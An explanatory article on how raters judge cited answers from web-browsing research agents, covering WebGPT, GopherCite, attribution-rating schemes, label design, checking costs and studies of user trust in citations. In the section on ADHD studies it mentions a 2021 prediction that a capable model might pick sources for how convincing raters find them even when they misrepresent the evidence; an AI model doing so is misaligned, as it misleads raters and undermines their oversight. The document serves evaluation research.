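# How raters can evaluate answers from web-browsing agents they cannot fully verify

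## What a browsing agent delivers and why a rater cannot check all of it

A browsing agent is an AI system that searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer or a long report from them. It usually adds citations, which link its sentences to their sources. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer one, often under the name "deep research". Developers, researchers and customers need to know whether the answers are good, so they pay or ask people, called raters, to judge them.

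Raters evaluate an answer claim by claim. A claim is one statement that somebody could check, usually a sentence or part of one. A patient rater can check most individual claims in a cited answer. Checking a whole report is much harder, and a rating is nearly always based on less checking than the number of links suggests.

### From a question to a cited answer

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes in full the steps an OpenAI prototype of the same name took to answer a question. The prototype was a version of the language model GPT-3 with a text-only browser and a short list of commands. It could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, or quote a passage, which saved the passage with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model issued a command to stop or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of the saved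 passages. The model then wrote its answer from the question and those passages.

OpenAI said it wanted citations because claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and it is easier for a rater to check whether a reliable source supports a claim than to research the claim from scratch.

Current agents run much the same loop for longer. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) boils it down to three actions (search, fetch a page, stop) and one act of writing:

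$$r = f_\theta(q, D)$$

Here q is the question, D is the pool of pages the agent fetched, f is the language model with parameters θ, and r is the report. Someone who reads only r cannot see what one more search would have added to D. The pool can be large. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes runs of 5 to 30 minutes that draw on hundreds of online sources.

Many systems also split the work among several agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a system in which a lead agent plans, subagents search in parallel, and a separate subagent handles the citations. The lead agent saves its plan to a memory file early on because the system cuts off its working text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to a passage from Anthropic's account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

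Information can be lost each time one component of a browsing agent passes material to the next. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the process to a game of telephone. They studied three open-source systems and judged each component only against the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copies snippets from single pages made mistakes in 3.8% of the sampled sentences. The component that summarizes all the pages returned for a query made mistakes in 62.0%, and the one that turns those summaries into research notes did so in 70.8%. Mistakes included dropped citations as well as invented facts. An AI judge assigned the labels and matched human verdicts on 76% of a 50-sentence sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between copying from one page and merging many is too wide to be explained by the judge's errors.

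The browsing record is the log of an agent's searches, the pages it opened, the passages it saved, and the notes it passed on. Raters often see only the finished text. One exception is *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a platform on which 17 university students and industry researchers voted on agents' intermediate steps as well as their reports.

### Who rates the answers, and for what

Some ratings are used to compare agents. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten PhD-level annotators scored 72 reports from six agents on breadth, depth and overall quality, with three annotators per report. None of these scales measures accuracy directly, though a rater may consider accuracy when scoring overall quality. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a report can score well on a benchmark's quality measure even when its individual citations can't be verified.

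Other ratings become training data. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared pairs of reports on the same question. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. Developers can use such labels to train a reward model to predict which answer raters would prefer, then use the model to select answers or train the agent. Nakano and colleagues trained one on about 16,000 human comparisons, kept another 5,500 for evaluation, and used the model to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. A rater's error then affects more than one report, because the reward model applies the same preference to answers that no person has read.

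Customers also have to decide whether to accept a piece of work. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reports that Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. Deloitte had disclosed that it used generative AI to help gather research, summarize and proofread. Some of the study's references led to sources that do not exist. Journalists at Guardian Australia later found that two costs in the appendix added up to A$659 million, where the report gave A$399 million. The first warning about the references came from a post on Reddit; Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths". Deloitte called the false references minor errors, and the government says it has been told that the report's findings stand. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in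 a million-dollar report*, covered a similar case in Canada, where a provincial healthcare report cited fake studies under the names of real researchers.

It is unclear whether a browsing agent produced any of the faulty passages. Even so, the officials faced the same problem as a rater. They had a polished text and a list of references, but no quick way to tell which references were sound.

### Four questions inside one rating

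Suppose someone asks an agent whether the town of Harnwick reduced injuries by lowering its speed limit. The town, the answer and the sources below are invented to show what a rater might be judging.

| | Sentence in the invented answer | Page it cites | What a full check would turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In April 2021 Harnwick cut the speed limit on its residential streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour. | The town council's traffic order | The order gives the same date, streets and limits. |
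| 2 | Over the next three years, injuries on those streets fell by 38%. | The county's collision report | The report gives a fall of 18%. |
| 3 | Drivers there now travel 7 miles per hour slower on average. | A press release from Safer Harnwick, which campaigned for the lower limit | The release contains the figure. Volunteers took the readings on two streets in one afternoon. |
| 4 | Researchers who compared 12 towns with lower limits to 12 similar towns without them found that injuries fell further where the limit was lower. | The researchers' journal article | The study is sound and the sentence reports it correctly. A larger study, of 160 towns, found no reduction in injuries. The answer omits it. |
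| 5 | The change has already paid for itself in lower medical costs. | None | Nothing in the answer shows where this came from. |

A rater who has to say whether this answer is accurate could be answering any of four questions:

1. Does the link open?
2. Does the page support the claim?
3. Does the page deserve belief?
4. Does the rest of the evidence agree?

Here, a page "supports" a claim if the claim follows from what the page says, whether or not the page is right. All four links in the Harnwick answer open, but the county report does not support the sentence about injuries. The press release supports the sentence about drivers' speeds, although a careful reader has little reason to believe the figure. The journal article is credible, but someone who read only that article would get the wrong idea of what researchers know.

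Browsing agents often cite working links to pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on research questions and fetched the pages they cited. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. GPT-5 Mini was the clearest example, with 99.3% of its links working but only 38.9% of its claims supported. Longer searches made the problem worse. As the cap on GPT-5.4's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, its share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while its shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92%.

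These figures may make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. An AI judge gave the verdicts, "uncertain" counted as failure, and the scoring treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, including some the agent may not have meant it to cover. The models also date from early 2026 or earlier. Even so, a rater who only opens a link and sees that the page is on the right subject has learned little about the claim.

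A claim can go subtly beyond its source. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) re-examined labels in SciFact, a public collection of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. One claim, labeled as supported, was that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer". But the abstract's finding of no convincing link covers only *common* variants of the gene. The abstract also mentions a rare mutation, found in 0.7% of patients and 0.4% of controls, which other research treats as raising the risk.

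The same re-examination found a real case similar to the omitted 160-town study. One SciFact claim is that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the paired abstract supports it. Newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. They measure a broader outcome than the older work did, so a rater could defend either verdict, but only after learning that the newer studies exist. In 2021, OpenAI predicted a worse version of this problem, in which a capable enough model would choose sources for how convincing people would find them, even where those sources misrepresent the evidence.

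A "no" to one question does not settle the others either. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents and found that 5% to 18% did not open. They then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they classed the address as probably never having existed. For Google's deep research agent, 18.5% of links were dead and 13.3% looked invented. For OpenAI's, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%, so about two thirds of its dead links had once led to a real page. A rater cannot check the evidence behind a dead link, but the claim may still be true. The checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, require one verdict on the cited source and another on all the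 evidence collected, and they do not allow a failure to obtain a page to count as a contradiction.

An uncited sentence can still deserve credit, because a source cited earlier may support it. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%. The next sentence attributes this to the layering of semiconductor materials. It has no citation, but it clearly relies on the same source, so a rater can check it there. A later sentence about panels that can withstand a Category 4 hurricane has no source anywhere in the report. The claim about Harnwick's medical savings has no source either, so the rater can only search for evidence.

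### The cost of checking everything

In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a single report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that checking one hard statement can take hours because the evidence is scattered across technical sources. Experts spent more than 400 hours on the final collection of 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds of checking. At that rate, a report with 200 claims would take about 85 hours to check. The time per claim is probably too high for an average statement, since the researchers deliberately sampled important and error-prone ones. Even if checking took half as long, a rater would need a full working week to check a report that an agent can write in half an hour.

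Even opening every link takes a long time. In tests by Rao and colleagues, Google's agent produced 113 links per question and OpenAI's produced 41. At two minutes a page, a rater would need nearly four hours just to skim the pages Google's agent linked to.

More raters would help less than one might hope, because the relevant expertise is so narrow. In the pilot, an annotator who specialized in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and made more errors on a report about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Outsiders would call those the same field. Second annotators with a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Annotators also became less attentive as the session went on. These observations are informal, but they fit the main study, where PhD-level specialists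 working alone in their own fields judged only about six in ten hidden test claims correctly.

Some cited pages remain inaccessible however much time the rater has. Rao and colleagues ran three models on questions from 32 academic and professional fields. Depending on the model, between 6.6% and 17.0% of cited addresses blocked the automated request, and most of those belonged to academic publishers. Nearly all the blocked pages were live in an ordinary browser, so a person can get further than a script, though perhaps only to an abstract and a request for payment. Failure rates also varied by subject, with 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failing in healthcare and medicine, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. Even when a page opens, it may have changed since the agent read it, and without a saved copy the rater cannot tell whether the agent misread the page or the page was edited later.

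The Harnwick answer has only five sentences. A rater could confirm the date of the new limit in a minute, and catch the error in the 38% figure in perhaps ten if the county's report is searchable. The 160-town study is harder to check because the answer doesn't identify it. A rater who searches for an hour without finding the study still cannot be sure it doesn't exist.

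## Choosing the question the rater answers

No rater can search for every study an agent left out, so task designers usually ask the narrower question of whether the cited material supports the answer. They still have to decide how much of the answer raters should judge at once, whether raters should score it or compare it with another, and which labels to offer. Three projects from 2021 and 2022, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, made these choices differently, and newer schemes mostly recombine them.

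### Three early schemes

For WebGPT, OpenAI's raters compared two answers to the same question. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim for how well supported it is and how relevant it is to the question.
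5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they say, and on coherence.
7. Give a final rating for overall usefulness, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

OpenAI encouraged raters to use their judgment in the final rating, but to worry most about unsupported information, then about whether the answer addressed the core question. Extra helpful detail came third, ahead of coherence and citation errors.

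A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to research claims themselves, because Nakano and colleagues thought that would be difficult and subjective. Some subjectivity remained, and OpenAI listed among its open questions what makes a source reliable and which claims are obvious enough to need no source. It also doubted that the model had learned much from the raters' finer distinctions.

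The project collected 21,548 comparisons at about ten minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours in total. Two raters agreed on 73% of comparisons, and a rater and a researcher agreed on 74%. A comparison counted as half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other picked a winner, so two people choosing at random would score a little over 50%.

For most of the project, raters had to complete every step, including marking individual claims, in only one comparison out of ten. In the rest, they could give just the final rating. Training used only that rating and treated "much better" the same as "better". Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other judgments, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

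The project also did not establish how many errors the raters missed. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. The 73% agreement rate doesn't measure missed errors, since two raters can agree when both overlook the same one.

DeepMind gave the raters of its GopherCite system a much smaller job. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes the system, which answered a question with a short claim and a single quotation from a web page. The software forced the quotation to match the page word for word. Raters saw the quotation and the page's title but not its address, and DeepMind instructed them not to use Google or any other outside tool.

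Raters then checked up to two boxes for each answer. "Plausible" meant that the answer would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in conversation. "Supported" meant that the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". An answer could meet either criterion without meeting the other. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page of strawberry trivia to that effect. Raters marked this answer supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. Asked when the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines that contain no date. Raters marked this answer plausible but not supported.

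Raters judged answers from GopherCite's best versions both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. Human-written answers paired with Wikipedia passages got 83.5% on the factual set. To provide training ratings, crowdworkers had to match the DeepMind researchers' own judgments 85% of the time, and only 24 of 100 did so in the first round of recruitment.

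*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's two-stage rating scheme, which has no preference rating. The rater first reads the system's text with the source hidden and says whether its meaning is clear. If it is, the rater sees the source and judges whether one could accurately put "according to this source" in front of the text. Every part of the text has to pass this second test.

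Suppose a system is asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies "he was 25 years old". The rater has to turn this into the complete statement "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released" before testing it. A source that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release as November 1968 supports that statement, even if it never mentions his age. The source is hidden from the rater at first because readers who can see it tend to fill in whatever the system left vague.

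Nine trained annotators judged the items, with five assigned to each. On the attribution question, pairs of annotators agreed 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. They agreed somewhat less with two of the researchers, who judged 50 items from each of two datasets (78% and 86%). With practice, they needed about 73 seconds to judge a conversational answer and 264 to judge a news summary. The test also distinguished models with access to the source from models without it. When Google compared models trained for the task on one set of conversational questions, 87% to 88% of answers with a clear meaning passed if the model had access to the source, and 22% to 25% passed if it did not.

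The question about meaning was less reliable. On news summaries, the annotators and the researchers agreed on it only 60% of the time, which was no better than chance given how often each group answered yes.

### Support or truth

Nakano and colleagues had three reasons for asking raters whether an answer's claims were supported by its references. They expected more accurate ratings, because support is easier to check than truth. They also expected less noise, because it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking support, and raters who agree more produce more useful training data. Finally, they wanted transparency, so that researchers could inspect how the system found its material and readers could follow the references.

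Raters agreed much more on Google's attribution question than on WebGPT's overall ratings. This is weak evidence for the second reason because Google's raters judged short texts against one known source, while WebGPT's compared two paragraph-length answers.

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI did ask raters to judge truth when they compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. They removed the references, hired new raters and told them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The researchers gave this result less weight than their main comparisons, partly because checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

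The main objection to judging support is that a page can support a claim that the wider evidence does not. Huang and colleagues argue that citation checks conflate "supported by a text" with "supported by scientific consensus". The cited source may be outdated or disputed, or the agent may have picked it because it agreed with the claim, a danger that Nakano and colleagues also raised. Citation checks also miss claims that have no citation.

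GopherCite's ratings differed widely depending on whether raters judged support or truth. DeepMind tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Raters who saw the quotations marked 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported. In a separate task, raters judged the same answers without the quotations but next to lists of known correct and incorrect answers, and marked only 22.2% both truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it said they burn them, based on a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*.

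TruthfulQA is designed to elicit false answers, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Part of the gap also comes from requiring systems to quote a source. Hardly anyone has published a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system asked about it has almost nothing true to quote.

The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims were false. Their instructions even told them not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was wrong. That rule seems like a mistake because it makes the verdict depend on the rater's general knowledge, so two raters who understand the same quotation equally well can reach different verdicts. Rashkin and colleagues avoid this by taking the source as given and leaving its quality to a separate evaluation.

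If a project needs to know both whether the sources support an answer and whether the answer is true, it's better to ask raters about each separately. TREC BioGen's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs*, written for a 2024 evaluation of answers to clinical questions, treat the references separately from the quality and factuality of the text.

Raters need time and expertise to judge whether a claim is true, however. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, a sentence counts as supported only if sources cover every factual part of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. A rater can't establish that without knowing the literature, and even the specialists in that study often misjudged claims when they worked alone. A rater with no such background and only ten minutes will probably judge whether the answer's sources back it up, even if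 the question is about truth.

Some recent tasks set a weaker standard than support by a web page. Hirsch and colleagues gave raters a sentence from a report along with the agent's plan, research notes and list of sources, and told them they didn't need to open any links. This method suits developers who want to know which component of an agent introduced a mistake. It would be a poor test of the finished report, because a sentence can match the agent's notes perfectly even if the agent misread the page when it wrote them.

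### One claim or the whole answer

Rashkin and colleagues gave one verdict for the whole text, so a single unsupported phrase was enough to fail it. They judged the text as a whole because two statements can each be faithful to a source and still mislead when a system combines them, for example by reversing the order of events.

The same rule would be useless for a long report. Suppose a report makes 200 claims and each has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are supported is

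$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

Fewer than two such reports in a hundred would pass, and the verdict would hardly distinguish a very good report from a terrible one.

Huang and colleagues rate single sentences. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or unresolved, the whole sentence gets that label. They chose not to divide sentences because splitting them introduces errors.

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) divides each sentence into subclaims. For each subclaim, raters pick up to three sentences from the source that give the strongest evidence for or against it, then score how well it is supported. If a subclaim is unclear on its own, such as "he was 25 years old", they can switch to a version that makes sense out of context. A second person can also check the selected evidence, which a bare "yes" would not provide.

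A less obvious problem with splitting an answer into claims is that some claims may be lost. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of a tool for auditing legal answers, annotators labeled the claims the tool had extracted, so they could not notice any it had dropped.

Someone also has to choose which claims to rate. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts picked five to eight central claims from each report and judged whether the citations supported them. An AI judge chose its own claims from the same reports. In a follow-up where both rated the same claims, agreement rose to 69% on whether claims were fully supported and 75% on whether individual citations were useful. Some of the earlier disagreement therefore came from rating different claims.

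A rater who works through an answer claim by claim is never asked what is missing, however small the claims are. Hwang and colleagues asked about this separately, having experts rate on a five-point scale whether the report covered everything they expected. That question is sensible for an expert, but a rater who doesn't know the subject has no expectations to compare the report with.

### A score or a comparison

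Raters often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to say how good either one is, and a reward model can learn directly from such choices. But the better answer may still be bad. GopherCite's raters could record a tie as both good or both bad, or say they were unsure. Without those options, the data can't distinguish a reluctant choice between two wrong answers from a choice between two right ones.

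Hwang and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, studied how much can be learned from comparing reports. Five experts ranked sets of three reports by awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes when the experts also rated relevance, coverage and citations separately.

Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55.0% of the time. The researchers say this rises to 82.9% with half credit for cases where just one expert called a tie. That can't be right as described, because even half credit for every disagreement would bring the total to only 77.5%. The 55.0% figure is safer to use, though some of the disagreement was over whether to call a tie. It isn't comparable with WebGPT's 73%, which includes half credit.

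Experts' rankings differed partly because they cared about different things. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations fully supported the claims. An overall ranking mixes these standards. Hwang and colleagues conclude that rankings work for comparing whole systems, where results average out over many reports, but that evaluators interested in a particular quality should ask about it directly.

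Hwang and colleagues list 12 benchmarks for research reports that include human judgments, including their own. Two collected only overall preferences between reports, six collected only judgments of separate qualities, and four collected both. In ten of the 12, the automated scoring includes a check of whether citations support claims.

A bare preference would not record what is wrong with the Harnwick answer. Suppose a rival answer has two sentences, both correctly cited: the town lowered its limit in April 2021, and injuries then fell by 18%. Under WebGPT's priorities the rival should win, since it contains nothing unsupported, but a rater who likes detail might still choose the longer Harnwick answer. Either way, the training data would record only the winner, and nobody could tell from it that the Harnwick answer had misreported the county's figure.

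### How many labels

A yes-or-no question about whether a page supports a claim is quick to answer, but "no" could mean that the page contradicts the claim, supports only a weaker version of it, or has nothing to do with it.

*Peerify* (2026), which checks statements in peer reviews against the paper under review, uses four labels:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The paper fully backs the statement. |
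| Partially supported | The paper backs a weaker version. A reviewer writes that a method beats all its rivals, and the paper shows that it beats most of them. |
| Not supported | The paper contradicts the statement, or the thing it describes plainly isn't there. |
| Not determined | The statement depends on outside knowledge, is too vague to check, or concerns something on which the paper offers no evidence either way. |

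The last label is a "cannot tell" option with conditions for its use, but it is still hard to separate from "not supported". If a reviewer mentions an experiment that the paper never describes, one rater could reasonably choose "not supported" because the experiment is absent, and another could choose "cannot tell" because the paper offers no evidence either way.

"Cannot tell" can also mean either that the evidence is unsettled or that the rater ran out of time or hit a paywall. Huang and colleagues distinguished between these. Their label "inconclusive" describes the evidence, and in the first round the experts separately recorded whether they were certain, confident or uncertain. They also had a label for sentences with no checkable facts, such as opinions. A form with one "unsure" button for all of these will produce results that are hard to interpret.

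Questions in the same task can have different numbers of labels. In *MedCite* (2025), which evaluates citations in medical answers, raters first decide whether all the citations for a statement, taken together, fully support it or not. They then decide whether each citation alone gives full, partial or no support. The rater may call the support partial if an article discusses a class of treatments and the statement names one treatment from that class.

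*GANDR* suggests that giving raters more labels need not greatly reduce agreement. Two annotators with legal training gave the same one of four labels to 88.5% of the claims, about as often as Google's annotators agreed on yes or no. The AI tool under test matched the annotators on only 45.8% of the claims they had agreed on. It often detected that a claim lacked full support but chose the wrong label for the problem. The annotators agreed with only 15 of the 35 "miscited" labels it gave.

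It therefore makes sense to collect the finer labels when raters have the training to use them, because the distinctions can't be recovered from yes-or-no ratings. The labels can still be merged later if necessary, as Huang and colleagues did when they scored automated checkers, counting both "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as unsupported.

### Two schemes applied to the Harnwick answer

The table below applies Google's attribution test and Huang and colleagues' labels to the five invented sentences, assuming the rater finds everything a full check would reveal.

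| | Sentence, in brief | Attribution test of Rashkin and colleagues | Label of Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The limit fell from 30 to 20 in April 2021. | Yes | Supported |
| 2 | Injuries fell by 38%. | No | Contradictory |
| 3 | Drivers travel 7 miles per hour slower on average. | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 4 | A study of 12 towns with lower limits and 12 without found a benefit. | Yes | Supported |
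| 5 | The change has paid for itself in medical costs. | No | Inconclusive |

The schemes give conflicting verdicts on the claim about drivers' speeds. The sentence passes the attribution test because, according to the press release, drivers are 7 miles per hour slower. Huang and colleagues require evidence sufficient to guarantee the claim, and volunteers' readings from two streets on one afternoon fall far short of that. A WebGPT rater might also find the support inadequate, because raters in that procedure judge whether the reference is reliable.

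Sentences 2 and 5 both fail the attribution test, but for different reasons, which Huang and colleagues' labels distinguish. The county's report shows that the 38% figure is wrong, so an editor could replace it with 18%. Nobody has shown that the claim about medical costs is wrong, but an editor would still have to look for evidence or delete it.

Sentence 4 passes under both schemes, even though the rater knows about the larger study, because it accurately reports what one group of researchers found and claims nothing more. If the agent had written that lower speed limits reduce injuries, the 160-town study would be evidence against the sentence, and the rater could no longer label it "supported" under Huang and colleagues' scheme. Attributing the finding to the researchers made the sentence accurate, but the answer is still just as misleading.

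Judged as a whole, the answer fails Google's test because of sentences 2 and 5. If the agent corrected the 38% to 18% and deleted the sentence about medical costs, the whole answer would pass, even though it would still include the campaigners' speed figure and omit the 160-town study.

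## Whether people open the sources, and what citations do to their trust

Every rating scheme in the previous section depends on somebody reading the evidence. GopherCite's raters saw the evidence as a quotation, but raters of browsing agents usually get links and have to decide which to open.

### What people do and what they say they do

Browsing logs are the best evidence on ordinary behavior. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses data from 900 US adults who let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025. About 58% of them ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, a short written answer with links to its sources. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without a summary.

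The 1% figure is probably a little low. The center counted a click only if the next page matched one of the first three links in the summary, so it missed anyone who used a fourth link or came back to a source later. It also collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, when Google may have cited different pages. But these problems are far too small to change the finding that few people check the sources.

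People describe themselves quite differently in surveys. The Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025 for its *Generative AI and news report 2025*. Among those who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. In a UK study that Ipsos ran for the AOP, a publishers' association, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more chat-like search.

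Part of the gap exists because the logs measure a share of visits, while the surveys measure a share of people. Someone who sees 20 summaries and clicks a source once could honestly answer "sometimes", even though their click rate is 5%.

That can't be the whole explanation. The logs contain 12,593 searches with an AI summary, made by about 520 people, or roughly 24 each over the month. If 1% of those searches led to a click on a cited source, there were about 126 clicks. Even if every click came from a different person, only about a quarter of these people opened a summary's source that month. This is hard to reconcile with a third of people doing so always or often.

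The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember what they did and tend to give answers that make them look good. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the ordinary search results below the summary. The Ipsos figures are even less direct evidence of behavior, since they record what people said they would do.

Surveys are more useful for learning why people click. PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage*, which covers the same six-country survey, reports that 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Many of the trusting people who clicked presumably wanted to read more about the subject and had no particular doubt about the answer.

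In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 51% of the people who clicked through from a chatbot to a news source said they wanted more detail. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news, but this wasn't their main reason for clicking. So even the 1% in the browsing logs probably includes many clicks made for reasons other than checking.

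### Opening sources during a paid task

Paid participants in experiments open more sources than people searching Google do, but still leave most of them closed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 US adults answer eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Four of the system's answers came with three links each. The researchers let participants choose whether to open the links but asked them not to search the web themselves.

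Participants opened at least one link for 25.8% of the answers that had any, but 189 people never opened a source and 45 did so every time they had the chance. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT, and they opened links for 63.8% of the answers that had any. The researchers note that thinking aloud can change how people behave. The tasks also differed, since people in the earlier study could ask ChatGPT for sources whenever they wanted them.

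He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, gave 372 people a task that called for more reading. Participants wrote a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and had to cite at least four sources that an AI assistant had found. The assistant's replies contained about 26 citations per participant. On average, participants opened sources 1.2 to 4.5 times and spent a total of 23 to 69 seconds reading them, depending on how the screen displayed the sources.

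Their essays cited about 5.4 sources, so under all four displays the average participant cited more sources than they had opened. They may have relied on the title and short extract the interface showed for each one.

Some studies also define checking very loosely. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants checked 9.8% of the answers that had citations, but checking only meant moving the mouse over a citation number, which made the web address appear. A reader who did this for the claim about drivers' speeds in the Harnwick answer might learn that the figure came from a campaign group, but could not learn that the answer misreports the county's injury figure.

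### Citations and trust

Citations could affect people's judgment even if people rarely open the sources. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested this with a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Their 4,927 participants matched the US adult population on gender and ethnicity, and roughly on age. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation.

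The researchers randomly assigned 785 people to see the answers with links and 814 to see them without. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these into a trust score from 1 to 7. Links raised the score by 0.091 points. Because both groups read the same text, this small increase came from the links alone.

For seven of the nine questions, the researchers also replaced one link in the answer shown to some of the participants who had links. Five of the replacements were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Participants did not spend significantly more or less time on the altered answers either.

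Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or invented, but they replaced only one link per answer. Their test therefore shows only that a single bad link does little to reduce trust in an answer. Participants might have trusted an answer less if every link had been bad, especially if they had opened several.

Google's own answers to the two remaining questions were already faulty. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, its AI included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. The researchers left this answer out of the bad-link test but kept it in the main comparison. Inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly increased trust, so the links made people more confident in a faulty answer, and one of those links led to the deflation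 article that had caused the error.

Ding and colleagues varied both the number of citations and their relevance. They invited 303 people to ask ten questions each, on any topic. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to three sentences if necessary and added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant pages, which the software found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got citations to pages from earlier participants' questions.

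On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation. The difference between one and five was not significant.

The paper's evidence that trust increased even when citations were random is weaker than its abstract suggests. In the main regression, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. A study of this size can't reliably distinguish that gain from zero. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person supplied around ten of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

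The 0.27-point penalty is puzzling because citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants looked at the addresses for fewer than one answer in ten. The answers whose random citations they did check averaged 7.55, which isn't low enough to reduce the overall average by that much. Chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got relevant ones may explain some of the penalty.

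Ding and colleagues found that participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking might have lowered their trust, or they might have checked because they already had doubts. The researchers favor the second explanation, which is consistent with their finding that participants who looked at a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less.

This result can be consistent with the survey in which people who trusted AI answers clicked more, because the survey compares different people while the experiment mostly compares different answers. Someone who generally trusts AI search may often follow links to read further, and still be most likely to check an answer that looks wrong.

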